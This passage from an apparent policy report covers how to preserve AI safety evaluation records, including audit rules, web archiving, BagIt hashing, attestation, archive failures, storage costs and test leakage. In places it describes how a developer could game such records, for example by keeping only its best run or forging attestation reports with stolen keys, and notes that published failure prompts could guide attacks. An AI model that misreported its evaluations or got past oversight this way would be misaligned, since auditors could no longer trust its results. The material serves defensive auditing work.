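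Several of these features would transfer to AI evaluation with few changes. Testers could close the file on M within 14 days of publishing the 98% score, then add corrections without deleting anything. An auditor who later found a different score could then see when it changed and why. US securities brokers can meet a similar requirement by using either storage that nobody can overwrite or a system that logs every change and can recreate the original record.

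The duty to keep unfavourable evidence would be at least as valuable. Financial auditors must retain significant information that is inconsistent with their final conclusion. An equivalent rule for M would require the developer to keep records of a failed run, a judge's disagreement, or a test of another snapshot with a lower refusal rate, making it much harder to keep only the logs of favourable tests. PCAOB standards also require workpapers that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand, similar to the standard in New York's original bill.

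AI testers could name an archivist, as the laboratory rules require. Without one, a record can be lost when an employee leaves or a storage account expires. If a laboratory closes, its records must go to the archive of the study's sponsor, and the FDA must receive written notice. The AI Act leaves member states to decide how to keep records available when an AI provider closes.

The FDA's requirement to keep samples of the tested substance is the nearest equivalent to keeping a model. For studies longer than four weeks, the laboratory must reserve a sample from each batch so that a later investigator can check what the animals received. Stored weights could serve the same purpose for M. The rules let laboratories discard fragile specimens once they have deteriorated too far to be useful, but weights do not deteriorate if someone maintains the copies. M's serving configuration is the fragile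 part, because the software and hardware needed to run the weights become obsolete.

Other features would be harder to apply to AI evaluations. A financial auditor's file is usually enough for a later inspector, because nobody expects to rerun a company's financial year. An evaluation file also supports reanalysis, but it isn't enough to rerun the evaluation. The retention periods don't transfer directly either. Keeping records for two years after approval may suit a drug whose maker has already submitted the full study to the FDA, but that period would end before a four-year AI certificate expired.

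The penalties depend on institutions that AI evaluation mostly lacks. The PCAOB can bar a firm from auditing public companies, and the FDA can keep a drug off the market if the supporting studies are unreliable. AI evaluators need no comparable licence, and a developer that loses the records of a voluntary test may face no legal consequence. Financial workpapers also belong to an outside firm, whereas developers run many AI safety tests themselves. In those cases, a seven-year rule would leave the only copy of the records with the company that a later audit could harm most.

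## How archiving standards work

Retention rules set how long a record must last, but a file in its ninth year is of little use to a regulator if nobody can find it, open it or show that it is genuine. Libraries and archives have standards for these problems, although they wrote most of them for books, websites and research data rather than AI tests. For example, the testers of M might want to deposit their evaluation record with an archive. Their files contain the 500 requests, the harness and its settings, M's answers, the judge's verdicts and the report. The report cites web pages about M and B, which the testers don't control and have to copy before making the deposit.

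### Copying the cited pages

Most web archives store their copies as WARC files. A WARC file is a series of records of what the capturing program sent and received. *The WARC Format 1.0*, the specification from IIPC, a consortium of national libraries and other archives, requires every record to have an identifier, a type, a length and the time the capture began, to the second. According to Dublin Core, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published this version in 2009 and version 1.1 in 2017.

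The format can store the program's request as well as the server's response, which matters because a server may send different pages to visitors in different countries or with different browsers. A record can also include an optional hash of its content, so the testers should check that their software adds one. Queries to a hosted model are usually web requests too, so the testers could in principle save their exchanges with M in the same format. They would first have to remove their secret account key, which such requests normally include.

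Perma.cc offers a simpler way to copy a few pages. According to Perma.cc's *User guide*, the user enters an address, and the service visits the page, stores a copy and returns a permanent link to it. Readers who follow the link see an interactive copy, a screenshot and a link to the live page. The guide tells users to check each copy because captures can fail. If a capture fails, the user can upload an image or PDF instead, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from the user rather than from Perma.cc's visit to the page.

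An auditor who later wants B's page as it was on the day of the test can use Memento, a method for requesting old versions of a page by date. *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013) describes the method. The auditor's software sends the page's address and the desired date to a service called a TimeGate, which chooses a stored copy and directs the software to it. The copy arrives with its own date, which also commits the server to keeping that version unchanged.

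The TimeGate may return the copy nearest the requested date or use another rule, so if the testers used B on March 1, the auditor might receive a copy from January. A second service, the TimeMap, lists all the copies an archive has on record. If the copies from January and April are identical, B's page probably didn't change in between, though its maintainers could have changed it and changed it back. Archives can also store the error a server returned, which could show that a safety report was not at its stated address on a given day.

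These methods work best for pages that arrive complete. An interactive leaderboard often arrives as an almost empty frame, and a script in the reader's browser then fetches the scores, sometimes only when the reader scrolls or picks a category. A simple archiving program saves the frame without requesting the scores. A program that uses a real browser does better, but it still saves only the views opened during archiving. The Internet Archive lists pages that rely heavily on scripts among the limits on what it can save, along with login walls, paywalls and sites that block bots.

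A page in the Wayback Machine can look complete but combine parts saved on different days, so a table of scores from June can appear under a heading from March. Testers who cite M's rank should therefore save a screenshot that shows the chosen filters and, if the operator offers it, the data file behind the table.

### Packing the files

The testers now have dozens of files, and the archive needs to check that all of them arrived intact. *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018) sets out rules for arranging files in a folder structure called a bag. A bag has a folder for the files themselves and at least one manifest, a text file that gives the name and hash of every file in that folder. The archive recalculates the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest.

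A bag is "complete" if every listed file is present, and "valid" if every hash also matches. A bag can be complete even if the testers left out half of M's answers, as long as they left them out of the manifest too. A bag may also omit some files and list web addresses where the recipient must download them. This saves space during a transfer, but until the archive has downloaded the files, they can still be lost to link rot, which the bag should protect against.

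In an example of a failed check from BioCompute Objects, a project for describing genetic analyses in a standard form, the checking program listed two description files as failed and warned that two hashes did not match. Such a warning can appear even when nobody has tampered with a file. Kunze and colleagues explain that some older tools change the characters at the ends of lines before calculating a hash, so the same file can produce different hashes on different systems. A file with an accented letter in its name can also appear to be missing because two systems encode the letter differently.

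BagIt doesn't describe what the files contain, so an archive needs other formats for that. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes machine-learning datasets in a form that programs can read, including each file's hash and the meaning of each column. It would suit the 500 requests. RO-Crate describes a whole piece of research. Its description file could record that M's answers came from a particular version of the harness, run on a particular revision of B. The testers write these descriptions themselves, so if they recorded the wrong revision, the archive would include that mistake.

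### A manifest for three files

A toy hash that is simple enough to calculate by hand shows how a manifest exposes a change. It turns a list of numbers into one number below 997. It starts with h = 1 and then, for each number x in the file, replaces h with

the remainder of (31 × h + x) after division by 997.

Suppose the testers have three very short files:

| File | Contents | Numbers | Toy hash |
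|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 requests, revision 3 | 500, 3 | 512 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, limit of 800 tokens | 0, 800 | 764 |
| Scores | 490 refusals, 10 other answers | 490, 10 | 209 |

For the scores, the first step gives 31 × 1 + 490 = 521. The second gives 31 × 521 + 10 = 16,161, which leaves a remainder of 209.

The manifest is the list 512, 764, 209. The testers apply the same hash to this list and get 543, then 648, then 357. The last number, 357, is the root, which depends on all three files. In a real bag, the root could be the hash of the "tag manifest", an optional file that lists the hashes of the manifests and of the bag's descriptions.

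The testers send only the number 357 to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The authority never receives the files, so this also works for confidential records.

Two years later, somebody changes the scores to 495 refusals and 5 other answers. The file's hash is now 359, which does not match the 209 in the manifest. If the same person also changes the manifest, the file passes the check, but the root becomes 507. The authority signed 357 and won't backdate a signature for 507. The timestamp therefore adds protection that BagIt lacks. Kunze and colleagues designed the manifests to detect accidental damage and recommend further measures, such as digital signatures, against deliberate attacks.

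The toy hash would not stop a forger, because appending the number 47 to the altered scores file brings its hash back to 209 and the root back to 357. Kunze and colleagues require BagIt software to support SHA-256 and SHA-512, hashes for which nobody has published a practical way to construct such a match. Because hashes can weaken over time, an archive can add a manifest with a stronger hash to an existing bag. It should have the new root timestamped while the old hash is still secure.

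If the root matches, the three files existed in exactly this form by the date of the timestamp, provided the authority's clock and signing key were reliable. The files could be much older. The match does not show that the record is complete, since the testers could have run B ten times and packed only the best run. The match also does not show that the run was honest. Somebody could have typed the scores by hand before calculating the first hash. A dishonest developer could timestamp several versions, one with 98% and another with 91%, and later reveal whichever was more useful. Registering the planned test in public before the run would make this harder.

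### Finding the files again

The archive next gives the record an identifier that readers can cite. For research data this is usually a DOI, a permanent identifier that a central registry links to a web address. If the archive moves the record, it updates the registry and the DOI still works. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* notes that many AI datasets have no such identifier, although Hugging Face and Kaggle issue DOIs.

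A DOI depends on its maintainer to keep the address up to date and the content available. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, a DOI is stable because of social and contractual commitments, whereas a hash is stable by construction. If the maintainers of B replaced 60 requests behind the same DOI, the DOI would stay the same, but the hash would no longer match.

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* describes several widely circulated versions of the Iris dataset, a collection of flower measurements that students and researchers have long used to test classification programs. In one, the 90th flower has a petal length of 5 instead of 4. The Iris results in many papers are therefore not strictly comparable. If the papers had included a hash of the data file, readers could at least have told which results used the same version.

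A hash identifies a file but doesn't show where to get it. Ristea and Mavroudis recall that in 2016, the removal of a small package called left-pad from npm, a public registry of program components, broke thousands of other programs. A hash of left-pad would have helped developers recognise a genuine copy, but only if someone still had one.

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, combines the two approaches. It stores the code and identifies each file, folder and version by a string computed from its content with the SHA-1 hash function. Anyone who has the harness from M's test can recompute its identifier without asking the archive. In 2017, researchers deliberately produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so the testers should also record a SHA-256 hash. For the rest of the record, a reader can use a DOI to find the files and a hash to check that they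 are unchanged.

### What the archive does with them

The standard model of a digital archive is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), which describes what an archive must do but not which software to use. Under OAIS, the testers send their bag to the archive as a submission package. The archive turns it into an archival package by adding information about the record's origin, its hashes, who may read it and how to interpret its formats. A later auditor receives a dissemination package, which may leave out confidential parts.

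OAIS also requires the archive to decide who its future readers will be and to keep the material understandable to them. An auditor in 2036 may never have seen the harness's log format, so the archive must keep a description of it or a program that reads it. If the format becomes obsolete, the archive may convert the logs to a new one. The converted file has a different hash, so the old timestamp does not cover it. The archive should therefore keep the original and document the conversion.

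Depositors can look for a certificate showing that an archive follows such practices. For the CoreTrustSeal, reviewers examine the archive's own written account of its funding, staff, storage and plans for closure. ISO 16363 sets out a stricter audit by outside inspectors. Neither group checks whether the deposited records are true.

Archives also keep several copies and regularly recalculate their hashes to check that the files have not changed, a property called fixity. The checks matter almost as much as the copies. Suppose an archive has two independent copies of M's answers, each with a 1% chance of unnoticed damage in any year. Without checks, the chance that a given copy is damaged within ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, and the chance that both are damaged is about 0.9%. If the archive checks both copies every year and replaces a damaged one from the good one, it loses the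 file only if both are damaged in the same year. Over ten years, the chance of that is about 10 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.1%.

As with web pages, keeping a second copy works only if the two copies are independent. Otherwise, a fire in a shared building, a faulty program that deletes files everywhere or a court order against the archive could destroy both.

### Connecting the answers to the model

These methods protect existing files, but none of them shows that M produced the answers in the deposited log. Hardware attestation could show this. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a design in which the provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter.

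When the system starts, the provider commits to the loaded weights and serving configuration, in effect by fixing their hash. The hardware then signs a report linking this commitment to a signing key, which the protected system uses to sign each answer. To check an answer from M, an auditor verifies the answer's signature, then verifies the hardware's report, and then compares the configuration in the report with the one from the original test. The auditor never needs to see the weights. If the provider had replaced M's weights, the report would be different, even if M's answers to the test prompts were the same.

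This works only for components that the report covers. A safety filter on a separate, unprotected server could change without affecting the report. The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys support the report, and trust the provider to have set the system up correctly. Ristea and Mavroudis acknowledge that the design does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. They add that commercial use would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that AI services currently lack.

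Ristea and Mavroudis did not build a prototype, but others have built parts of such a system. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues ran benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, inside protected hardware. They aimed to let an auditor and a developer work together without revealing the test questions to the developer or the weights to the auditor. Apple has gone further in practice. Since 2024, its Private Cloud Compute service has let a user's device check, before it sends any data, that the server runs software Apple has publicly logged. However, Apple designs both the devices and the servers, and the check protects users' privacy but does not connect a safety report to a model.

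In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, the most serious recent setback for attestation. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the memory traffic of servers with Intel and AMD processors and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with those keys can forge a report for an unprotected system. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is difficult for an outside criminal to get but not for a company that owns the data centre. For an auditor who suspects the provider, attestation on such hardware is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the cryptography, unless someone independent controls access to the machines.

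### When the archive fails

A work can have a permanent identifier, such as a DOI, without any archive holding a copy. For *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved* (2024), Martin Paul Eve looked for some 7.4 million works with DOIs in the main archives for scholarly journals. About 58% were in at least one archive, and 28%, more than two million works, appeared to be in none. Eve excluded the remaining 14%, for example because they were too recent or were not journal articles, so nearly a third of the works assessed appeared to be unpreserved.

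Most of the unpreserved articles were probably still on their publishers' websites, and some may have been in libraries that the study did not search. But if the publishers closed, the DOIs would no longer lead to the articles. Eve's figures cover journal articles, which have had organised archives for decades, and don't show how well repositories preserve AI datasets.

Archives can also close. WebCite, which scholars and Wikipedia editors used to save cited pages, stopped accepting new ones in 2019, and its existing copies have since been unavailable for long periods. Perma.cc's *Contingency Plan* calls for the service, if it had to shut down, to keep existing links working for at least two years and look for a new host. For at least ten years after that, it would redirect readers to the best available copy. The plan describes Perma.cc's present intent and gives users no legal right to any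 of this, so a developer with a ten-year retention duty could not rely on it alone.

Attacks are another risk. In October 2024, intruders stole data on 31 million user accounts from the Internet Archive, while a flood of automated traffic knocked its sites offline. The Wayback Machine came back within days, but at first people could read old copies and not save new ones. The stored pages apparently survived, but anyone who needed to save a safety report that week, before the company edited it, had to use another service.

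A slower problem is that more websites are blocking archives from copying them. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 241 sites, including those of the *New York Times* and *USA Today*, were blocking the Internet Archive's crawler, the program that collects pages. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* cites Nieman Journalism Lab figures showing that 87% of the sites belonged to the owner of *USA Today*, so the number of separate decisions was much smaller. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that by May the same lab had counted more than 340 local news sites that restricted the Archive. The two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first covered several countries and the second only local sites in the United States.

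Blocking can also affect existing copies. The Nieman Journalism Lab, quoted in Techdirt, reports that searching the Wayback Machine for the *Des Moines Register* returned only a message that the site was excluded.

The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive for training. This fear has some basis, since a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis found Internet Archive data in major training datasets, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. The Archive replies in *Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* that it limits and monitors automated access. When publishers block the Archive, auditors lose evidence, because news reports are sometimes the best record of what an AI company changed, such as the sentence OpenAI deleted from its GPT-4.5 system card.

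The counts cover news sites, not the pages of AI developers or benchmark platforms, but the technical obstacle extends beyond news sites. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Sustaining the Infrastructure of Web Archiving* (2026), a report from a conference of web archivists, describes anti-scraping systems that treat archives' crawlers like commercial scrapers. Some crawls have saved only human-verification pages. Software can record these captures as successful, so archivists now spend more time monitoring their crawls. Many of the open-source tools they use also have little funding, and some depend on a single maintainer.

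Testers can avoid part of this problem by saving the cited pages themselves on the day they publish. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Perma Tools* describes Scoop, a program that captures pages through a browser and lets users sign the copies. The signature shows who made the copy and whether it was changed later. If the developer whose claim is in dispute made the copy, one from an independent archive will be more convincing.

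### Archived pages in court

The customer who sues M's developer over the 98% claim has to persuade a judge that the saved page is authentic. US federal courts generally accept pages from the Wayback Machine if somebody with relevant knowledge vouches for them. In *Novak v. Tucows* (2009), the appeals court in New York upheld a decision to exclude such pages because nobody had vouched for them. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), the same court accepted them after an Internet Archive employee explained at trial how the archive works and compared the pages with its records.

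Courts disagree about whether a party can use an archived web page as evidence without a statement from the archive. Some have treated the Wayback Machine as reliable enough to accept its dates without a witness. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), however, the appeals court in New Orleans held that a private archive's accuracy could reasonably be questioned. A careful litigant will therefore get a statement from the archive. The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, offers a standard affidavit for this purpose.

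Hashes and timestamps make it easier to prove that electronic records are unaltered. Since December 2017, the US Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic copy matches its original, which the committee that drafted the rule said is usually done by comparing hashes. In the European Union, a "qualified" timestamp, from a provider under official supervision, creates a legal presumption that its date is accurate and that the data has not changed since, which the opposing side then has to disprove.

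## What preservation costs

At current prices, ten years of storage costs about $50 for a large set of saved answers and about $5,000 for the weights of a very large model. For the answers, staff time costs much more than storage. Keeping the old model ready to query would cost millions of dollars.

### Taking records in, storing them and giving access

The most detailed figures come from archives of research data. *Keeping Research Data Safe 2* (Beagrie, Lavoie and Woollard, 2010) analysed what the Archaeology Data Service, a British archive, spent over five years on 24 of its collections. Staff accounted for half of the £251,438 total and storage for a fifth. Of the staff costs, 55% went on work up to and including ingest, when an archive checks files and adds them to its holdings. Giving readers access took 31%, and preserving the files only 15%.

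The UK Data Archive, which holds mainly social science data, found a similar pattern when its staff of about 50 reported how they had spent June 2009. Ingest took 21.5% of costs, access 16.9%, and storage and preservation planning 3.1%. The figures are rough, since they cover one month and include some work unrelated to preservation.

Other studies also found that much of the cost comes at the start. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal et al., 2012) reviewed several cost projects, including LIFE, run by University College London and the British Library. It reports that a significant part of the total cost, half in some studies, comes at ingest. At the Dutch archive DANS, however, preservation and system development were the most expensive activities. *Costs Factsheet*, an overview of cost models, attributes this partly to DANS still building its system.

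Hours are more useful than percentages for estimating the cost of a single deposit. In 2005–6, the UK Data Archive estimated three hours to evaluate a dataset, one hour to two days for licences, a day to convert the files, an hour to check for personal information and two to eight hours to write the catalogue record. The total, including smaller tasks, is 22 to 42 hours before anyone uses the data, counting a day as 7.5 hours. AI testers may need less time for conversion because a harness writes all its logs in one format, but an hour would rarely be enough to check thousands of answers about poisons.

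### Media prices and interest rates

An archive that accepts M's record for ten years also has to estimate what drives will cost in the ninth. David Rosenthal, who worked on digital preservation at Stanford University Libraries, treats this as a question about an endowment, a sum deposited with the data that, invested at interest, pays for all later storage. Suppose storage costs C in the first year, its price falls by a share k each year, and unspent money earns interest r, both after inflation. In a simplified version with one payment a year, the endowment for n years is

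E = C × Σ [(1 − k) / (1 + r)]^t, for t from 0 to n − 1.

With interest at 2%, the endowment equals this many years of storage at the first year's price:

| Yearly fall in price | To store for 10 years | To store for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| None | 9.2 | 44 |

A century of storage costs hardly more than a decade if prices fall quickly, but almost five times as much if they stop falling. Interest matters most when prices are flat, where a rate of 4% would reduce the figure from 44 to about 25. If prices fall, the same rate would reduce it only from 8.5 to 7.4.

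Rosenthal and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that also included drive lifetimes and varying interest rates. They warned that disk prices, which had fallen by at least 30% a year for three decades, would fall much more slowly. *Economic Model of Long-Term Storage* (Rosenthal, 2017) later dropped most of the other details because they mattered much less than the uncertainty about these two rates. The uncertainty is smaller for a ten-year retention period, for which the estimates in the table differ by a factor of less than three.

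### The price rise of 2026

Memory and storage prices rose in 2026. According to StoreHub (2026), a report on storage research, the price of a terabyte of server memory went from about $4,100 to $14,400 in nine months as AI companies bought up supplies. Business flash drives went from $80–$150 per terabyte towards $500, and the two largest makers of hard disks had effectively sold all they could produce that year.

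Kretzschmar's receipts for ordinary hard drives, cited in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (2026), show a price of $18.00 per terabyte in November 2018 and $12.50 in November 2024, a fall of about 6% a year. Two years later the same 20-terabyte drive cost $549.99 on sale, or $27.50 per terabyte, which is more than twice the 2024 price and about 50% more than the 2018 price.

The price of rented storage has risen much more slowly. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, raised its monthly price per terabyte by 16% on May 1, from $6 to $6.95. This may be partly because such companies still use drives they bought earlier. If so, larger increases could follow. Customers who rented storage also missed most of the earlier falls in drive prices. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the standard prices of four cloud services had dropped by at most 3% a year up to 2012.

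The same researchers had simulated a one-year doubling of disk prices, like the one that followed the 2011 floods in Thailand. The doubling had little effect on the endowment if prices otherwise fell quickly, but a large effect if they fell slowly, especially if it came just as the drives needed replacing. An archive that bought disks with a four-year life in 2022 is due to replace them in 2026, when prices have risen. The 2026 rise supports Rosenthal's warning against projecting past falls into the future, but it doesn't show that prices will keep rising. In *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), Rosenthal notes that disk density has grown by only about 11% a year since 2010, but that a new recording method, in large-scale production since early 2025, could speed up that growth.

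### Three cases

These estimates assume three copies stored for ten years at Backblaze's price of $6.95 per terabyte per month, with no change in price and no interest. If an evaluation produces 100,000 transcripts of 200 KB each, one copy takes up 20 GB, or 0.02 terabytes. Storing three copies costs about $50 (7.2 terabyte-months). A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Storing three copies costs $5,004 (720 terabyte-months).

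Three copies with one company are not independent, so a careful archive would divide them between providers. At the $7.99 that Wasabi (2026) charges, the totals would be $58 and $5,753. Fees can add to these totals. Rosenthal reports a Wasabi survey in which organisations that exceeded their cloud storage budgets had spent about double the advertised price, though Wasabi has an interest in the result. AWS's *Amazon S3* page lists an extra 40 KB of billed data for every object stored in its cheapest archive classes. That would add 20% to the billed size of 100,000 separate transcripts, but almost nothing if the testers combined them into a few large files.

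For the transcripts, staff time costs much more than storage. Describing and depositing the record would add $1,920 if it takes 32 hours, the midpoint of the UK Data Archive's range, at an assumed $60 an hour. Redaction can cost far more. A 200 KB transcript has roughly 33,000 words, which would take over two hours to read. If a program instead marks suspicious passages and a person spends five minutes checking each transcript, the cost would be $5 per transcript, or $5,000 for 1% of the transcripts and $500,000 for all of them.

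Keeping the model callable requires accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. If each has 192 GB of memory, the weights alone fill 11 of them, and two servers with eight each would be a more realistic minimum. At an assumed rent of $3 per accelerator per hour, keeping 16 on standby for ten years costs

16 × $3 × 87,600 hours = $4,204,800.

The developer could instead load the weights only when an auditor asks. Suppose one asks once a year, and each time the 16 accelerators run for two days and an engineer spends 40 hours getting the old software to work. Each request costs $2,304 for machines and $2,400 for staff.

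| What is kept for ten years | Storage | Staff | Machines | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, nothing redacted | $50 | $1,920 | None | $2,000 |
| Transcripts, a person checks 1% | $50 | $6,920 | None | $7,000 |
| Transcripts, a person checks all | $50 | $501,920 | None | $502,000 |
| Weights | $5,004 | $1,920 | None | $6,900 |
| Weights, loaded ten times | $5,004 | $25,920 | $23,040 | $54,000 |
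| Weights, always callable | $5,004 | $1,920 | $4,204,800 | $4.2 million |

The total for the transcripts depends mainly on how many a person has to check, and the total for the model depends on how many hours the accelerators run. Doubling the price of storage would add only $50 to the first three rows and about $5,000 to the others. The $3 rent is a guess, but even at 30 cents, constant standby would cost 84 times as much as storing the weights. A provider could reduce the cost by sharing accelerators among several old models, but auditors would then have to wait.

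The estimate for weights leaves out protection against theft, which could cost a developer more than the storage. It also covers only the model, and an auditor of M would need the filters and system prompts as well. Those take up little space, but somebody has to keep them working.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project led by researchers at Princeton University, ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. Its published logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 10 GB of text at four bytes per token. Storing three copies for ten years would cost $25, less than 0.1% of the cost of the runs. Including 32 hours of staff time would raise this to about 5%. Keeping a trillion-parameter model on standby would cost about a hundred times as much as the whole evaluation.

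Copies of the web pages that a report cites are also cheap. infoDOCKET lists the monthly prices that Perma.cc introduced in 2019 for individuals without a sponsoring library: $10 for 10 new links, $25 for 100 and $100 for 500. Testers could therefore save 60 pages in one month for $25. Interactive leaderboards need a more capable service, such as Webrecorder. Its *Flexible Pricing for Your Needs* lists plans that start at $30 a month for 100 GB.

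### Who pays

The developer is the obvious choice to pay for preserving its own evaluations, because it profits from the model and preservation costs little compared with the tests. But if it pays monthly, it can stop paying, and an unfavourable record might then disappear without anyone deciding to delete it. Paying an independent archive for the whole ten years in advance would remove that risk, although the archive would then bear the risk of rising prices.

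Payment in advance also suits academic testers, whose grants usually end long before the retention period does. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that a temporary shortage of money can permanently destroy data in rented storage, and that customers may be able to afford to store their data but not to retrieve it. Backblaze reduces the retrieval risk by letting customers download up to three times the amount they store for free. But an endowment needs an institution that can hold money for years, and most university libraries worked on annual budgets and could not carry reserves forward.

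Small evaluators have a stronger complaint, because the fixed costs fall hardest on them. Among the Archaeology Data Service's 12 smallest collections, the median cost was £88.06 per megabyte, compared with £1.54 among the 12 largest. These figures exaggerate the burden, because a small collection has few megabytes to pay for. At the higher rate, the smallest collection in the sample, at 8 MB, would cost about £700. But staff costs hardly varied with size, and the same would probably be true of AI records. If M's 500 answers were 200 KB each, storing three copies for ten years would cost 25 cents, but describing them could still take 32 hours. That work would cost $1,920, which a company can absorb more easily than a doctoral student who maintains a benchmark unpaid.

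The price rise has made it harder for such groups to run their own archives. StoreHub estimates that, between the proposal and the award, fixed academic equipment budgets lost 40% to 60% of their purchasing power for high-memory systems. Large non-profits have the same problem. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *AI Hard Drive Shortage Makes Archiving the Internet Harder* that it was extending the life of its existing hardware where possible.

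Shared repositories are the best answer to this objection, since they spread the cost of equipment and specialist staff over many deposits. If a repository has fixed costs of $500,000 a year, each deposit's share is $50,000 when there are ten a year and $500 when there are a thousand. There is some evidence that sharing reduces costs in practice. Charles Beagrie Ltd's *Keeping Research Data Safe Factsheet* reports that the UK's National Crystallography Service cut its storage costs by 41% when it moved from its own labour-intensive system to a shared, highly automated one.

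A repository can't take over all the work, because only the testers know which prompt they used or why a run failed. They can do their part cheaply if they do it early. The factsheet cites a Dutch government project which estimated that creating a batch of 1,000 records properly costs about €333, while repairing a badly described batch ten years later may cost €10,000. A harness that writes the model name, settings and dataset revision into every log would save small evaluators much of the €333. The repository also needs permanent funding, and the benchmark authors who most need the repository are the least able to pay for it, so the money would have to come from research funders, governments or the developers whose models they test.

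## Evaluation records that cannot be made public

Few evaluation records are available, and storage costs are too low to explain why. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that claimed a compressed model (one shrunk to reduce running costs) performs as well as the original. None had released the item-level results an outsider would need to check the claim, although the results for a few thousand questions fit in a few megabytes.

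Some testers probably never thought of publishing their evaluation records, but others have reasons not to. Publication may spoil the test or help an attacker. Testers may also choose not to keep a record at all because of privacy law or fear of lawsuits.

### Test questions in the training data

If B's 500 requests are on the web, the developer's next model may learn to refuse those exact requests but still answer new ones of the same kind. Its score would then be poor evidence of safety. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong signs of such leakage in about half of 31 models. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives an example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones.

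In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over a network. By this rule, the testers leaked B to M's developer just by running it. Where preventing leakage conflicts with reproducibility, they would give up reproducibility and replace fixed benchmarks with procedures that testers repeat with new questions. In the Konwinski Prize, for example, teams submit models that repair software. The organisers freeze the models for three months and then test them on faults that users reported in the meantime, which no entrant could have trained on. The researchers did this work at Kaggle, a Google company that hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the method does solve the leakage problem.

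Supporters of item-level release answer that nobody can audit results from an average score alone. When scores rise from one year to the next, the models may have improved, the questions may have become too easy, or the answers may have leaked, and the average does not show which. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds that developers can filter published questions out of their training data, and that outsiders can use published answers to investigate a suspected leak. Filtering depends on the developer's goodwill, so that argument is weakest for a developer who would gain from the leak.

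The two positions conflict mainly over questions that testers want to use again. Sculley and colleagues regard an evaluation as a result from one point in time. Once the testers have replaced B's requests, leakage gives them little reason to keep the old ones secret, and publishing them cannot change the answers M has already given. New requests also make the old record more valuable. If M refuses 98% of the spring requests and 91% of the autumn ones, an auditor needs both sets to judge whether the autumn requests were harder. An embargo lets testers reuse questions for a while, but outsiders cannot check the score until it ends.

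### Public and private tests compared

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content includes the questions, the correct answers, the scoring rule and the method of combining scores. The design is what the test is meant to measure, together with the evidence that it does so. They compare five tests:

| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admission test | Secret, with supervised sittings | Public, with studies of how well scores predict college grades |
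| Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by the US standards agency NIST | Secret, often even after the test | Published protocols and error analyses, with few details of the tasks |
| SEAL, run by the data company Scale AI | Secret | Broad methods public, details secret |
| Chatbot Arena | New requests from users, with a public rating formula | Largely public |
| HELM, run by Stanford University | Public, except for some medical items | Public |

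Truong and colleagues conclude that testers should keep a test's content private and renew it, and make its design fully public. None of the five tests does this perfectly. The SAT comes close, but the researchers point out that it is easier to protect, because students remember few questions, whereas a tester must send a hosted model the full text every time.

M's auditor could learn from the public design what B counts as a refusal, but could not recount the 490 refusals without the private content. Readers would have to trust whoever holds that content. NIST has no commercial stake in the results. Scale AI, however, also supplies training data to developers, and Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble Scale AI's tests.

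Evaluators who wanted to keep their questions from the developer of a hosted model used to have to rely on the developer's promise not to store them. Trask and colleagues tried a technical alternative with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and unpublished prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google sent the model into protected hardware of the kind used for attestation, and the evaluator, the non-profit AVERI, sent in the prompts. The design keeps the prompts from Google and the weights from AVERI.

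The protection was incomplete because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services verified the hardware's report. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. The method also creates a preservation problem. When the parties shut down the protected system after the test, its memory keys disappear, so someone has to take the answers out first. In this pilot, AVERI decrypted and scored the answers itself, so it could keep them.

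### Answers that could help an attacker

M's ten failures are the most useful part of the record for an auditor and may be the most dangerous to publish. If one of them is a working recipe for a poison, publishing it would cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. The requests can be dangerous too, since a list of wordings that got past M's safeguards is a guide to attacking M and perhaps similar models. Restricting access reduces these risks, but only deletion eliminates them, because employees can leak a restricted file and intruders can steal it.

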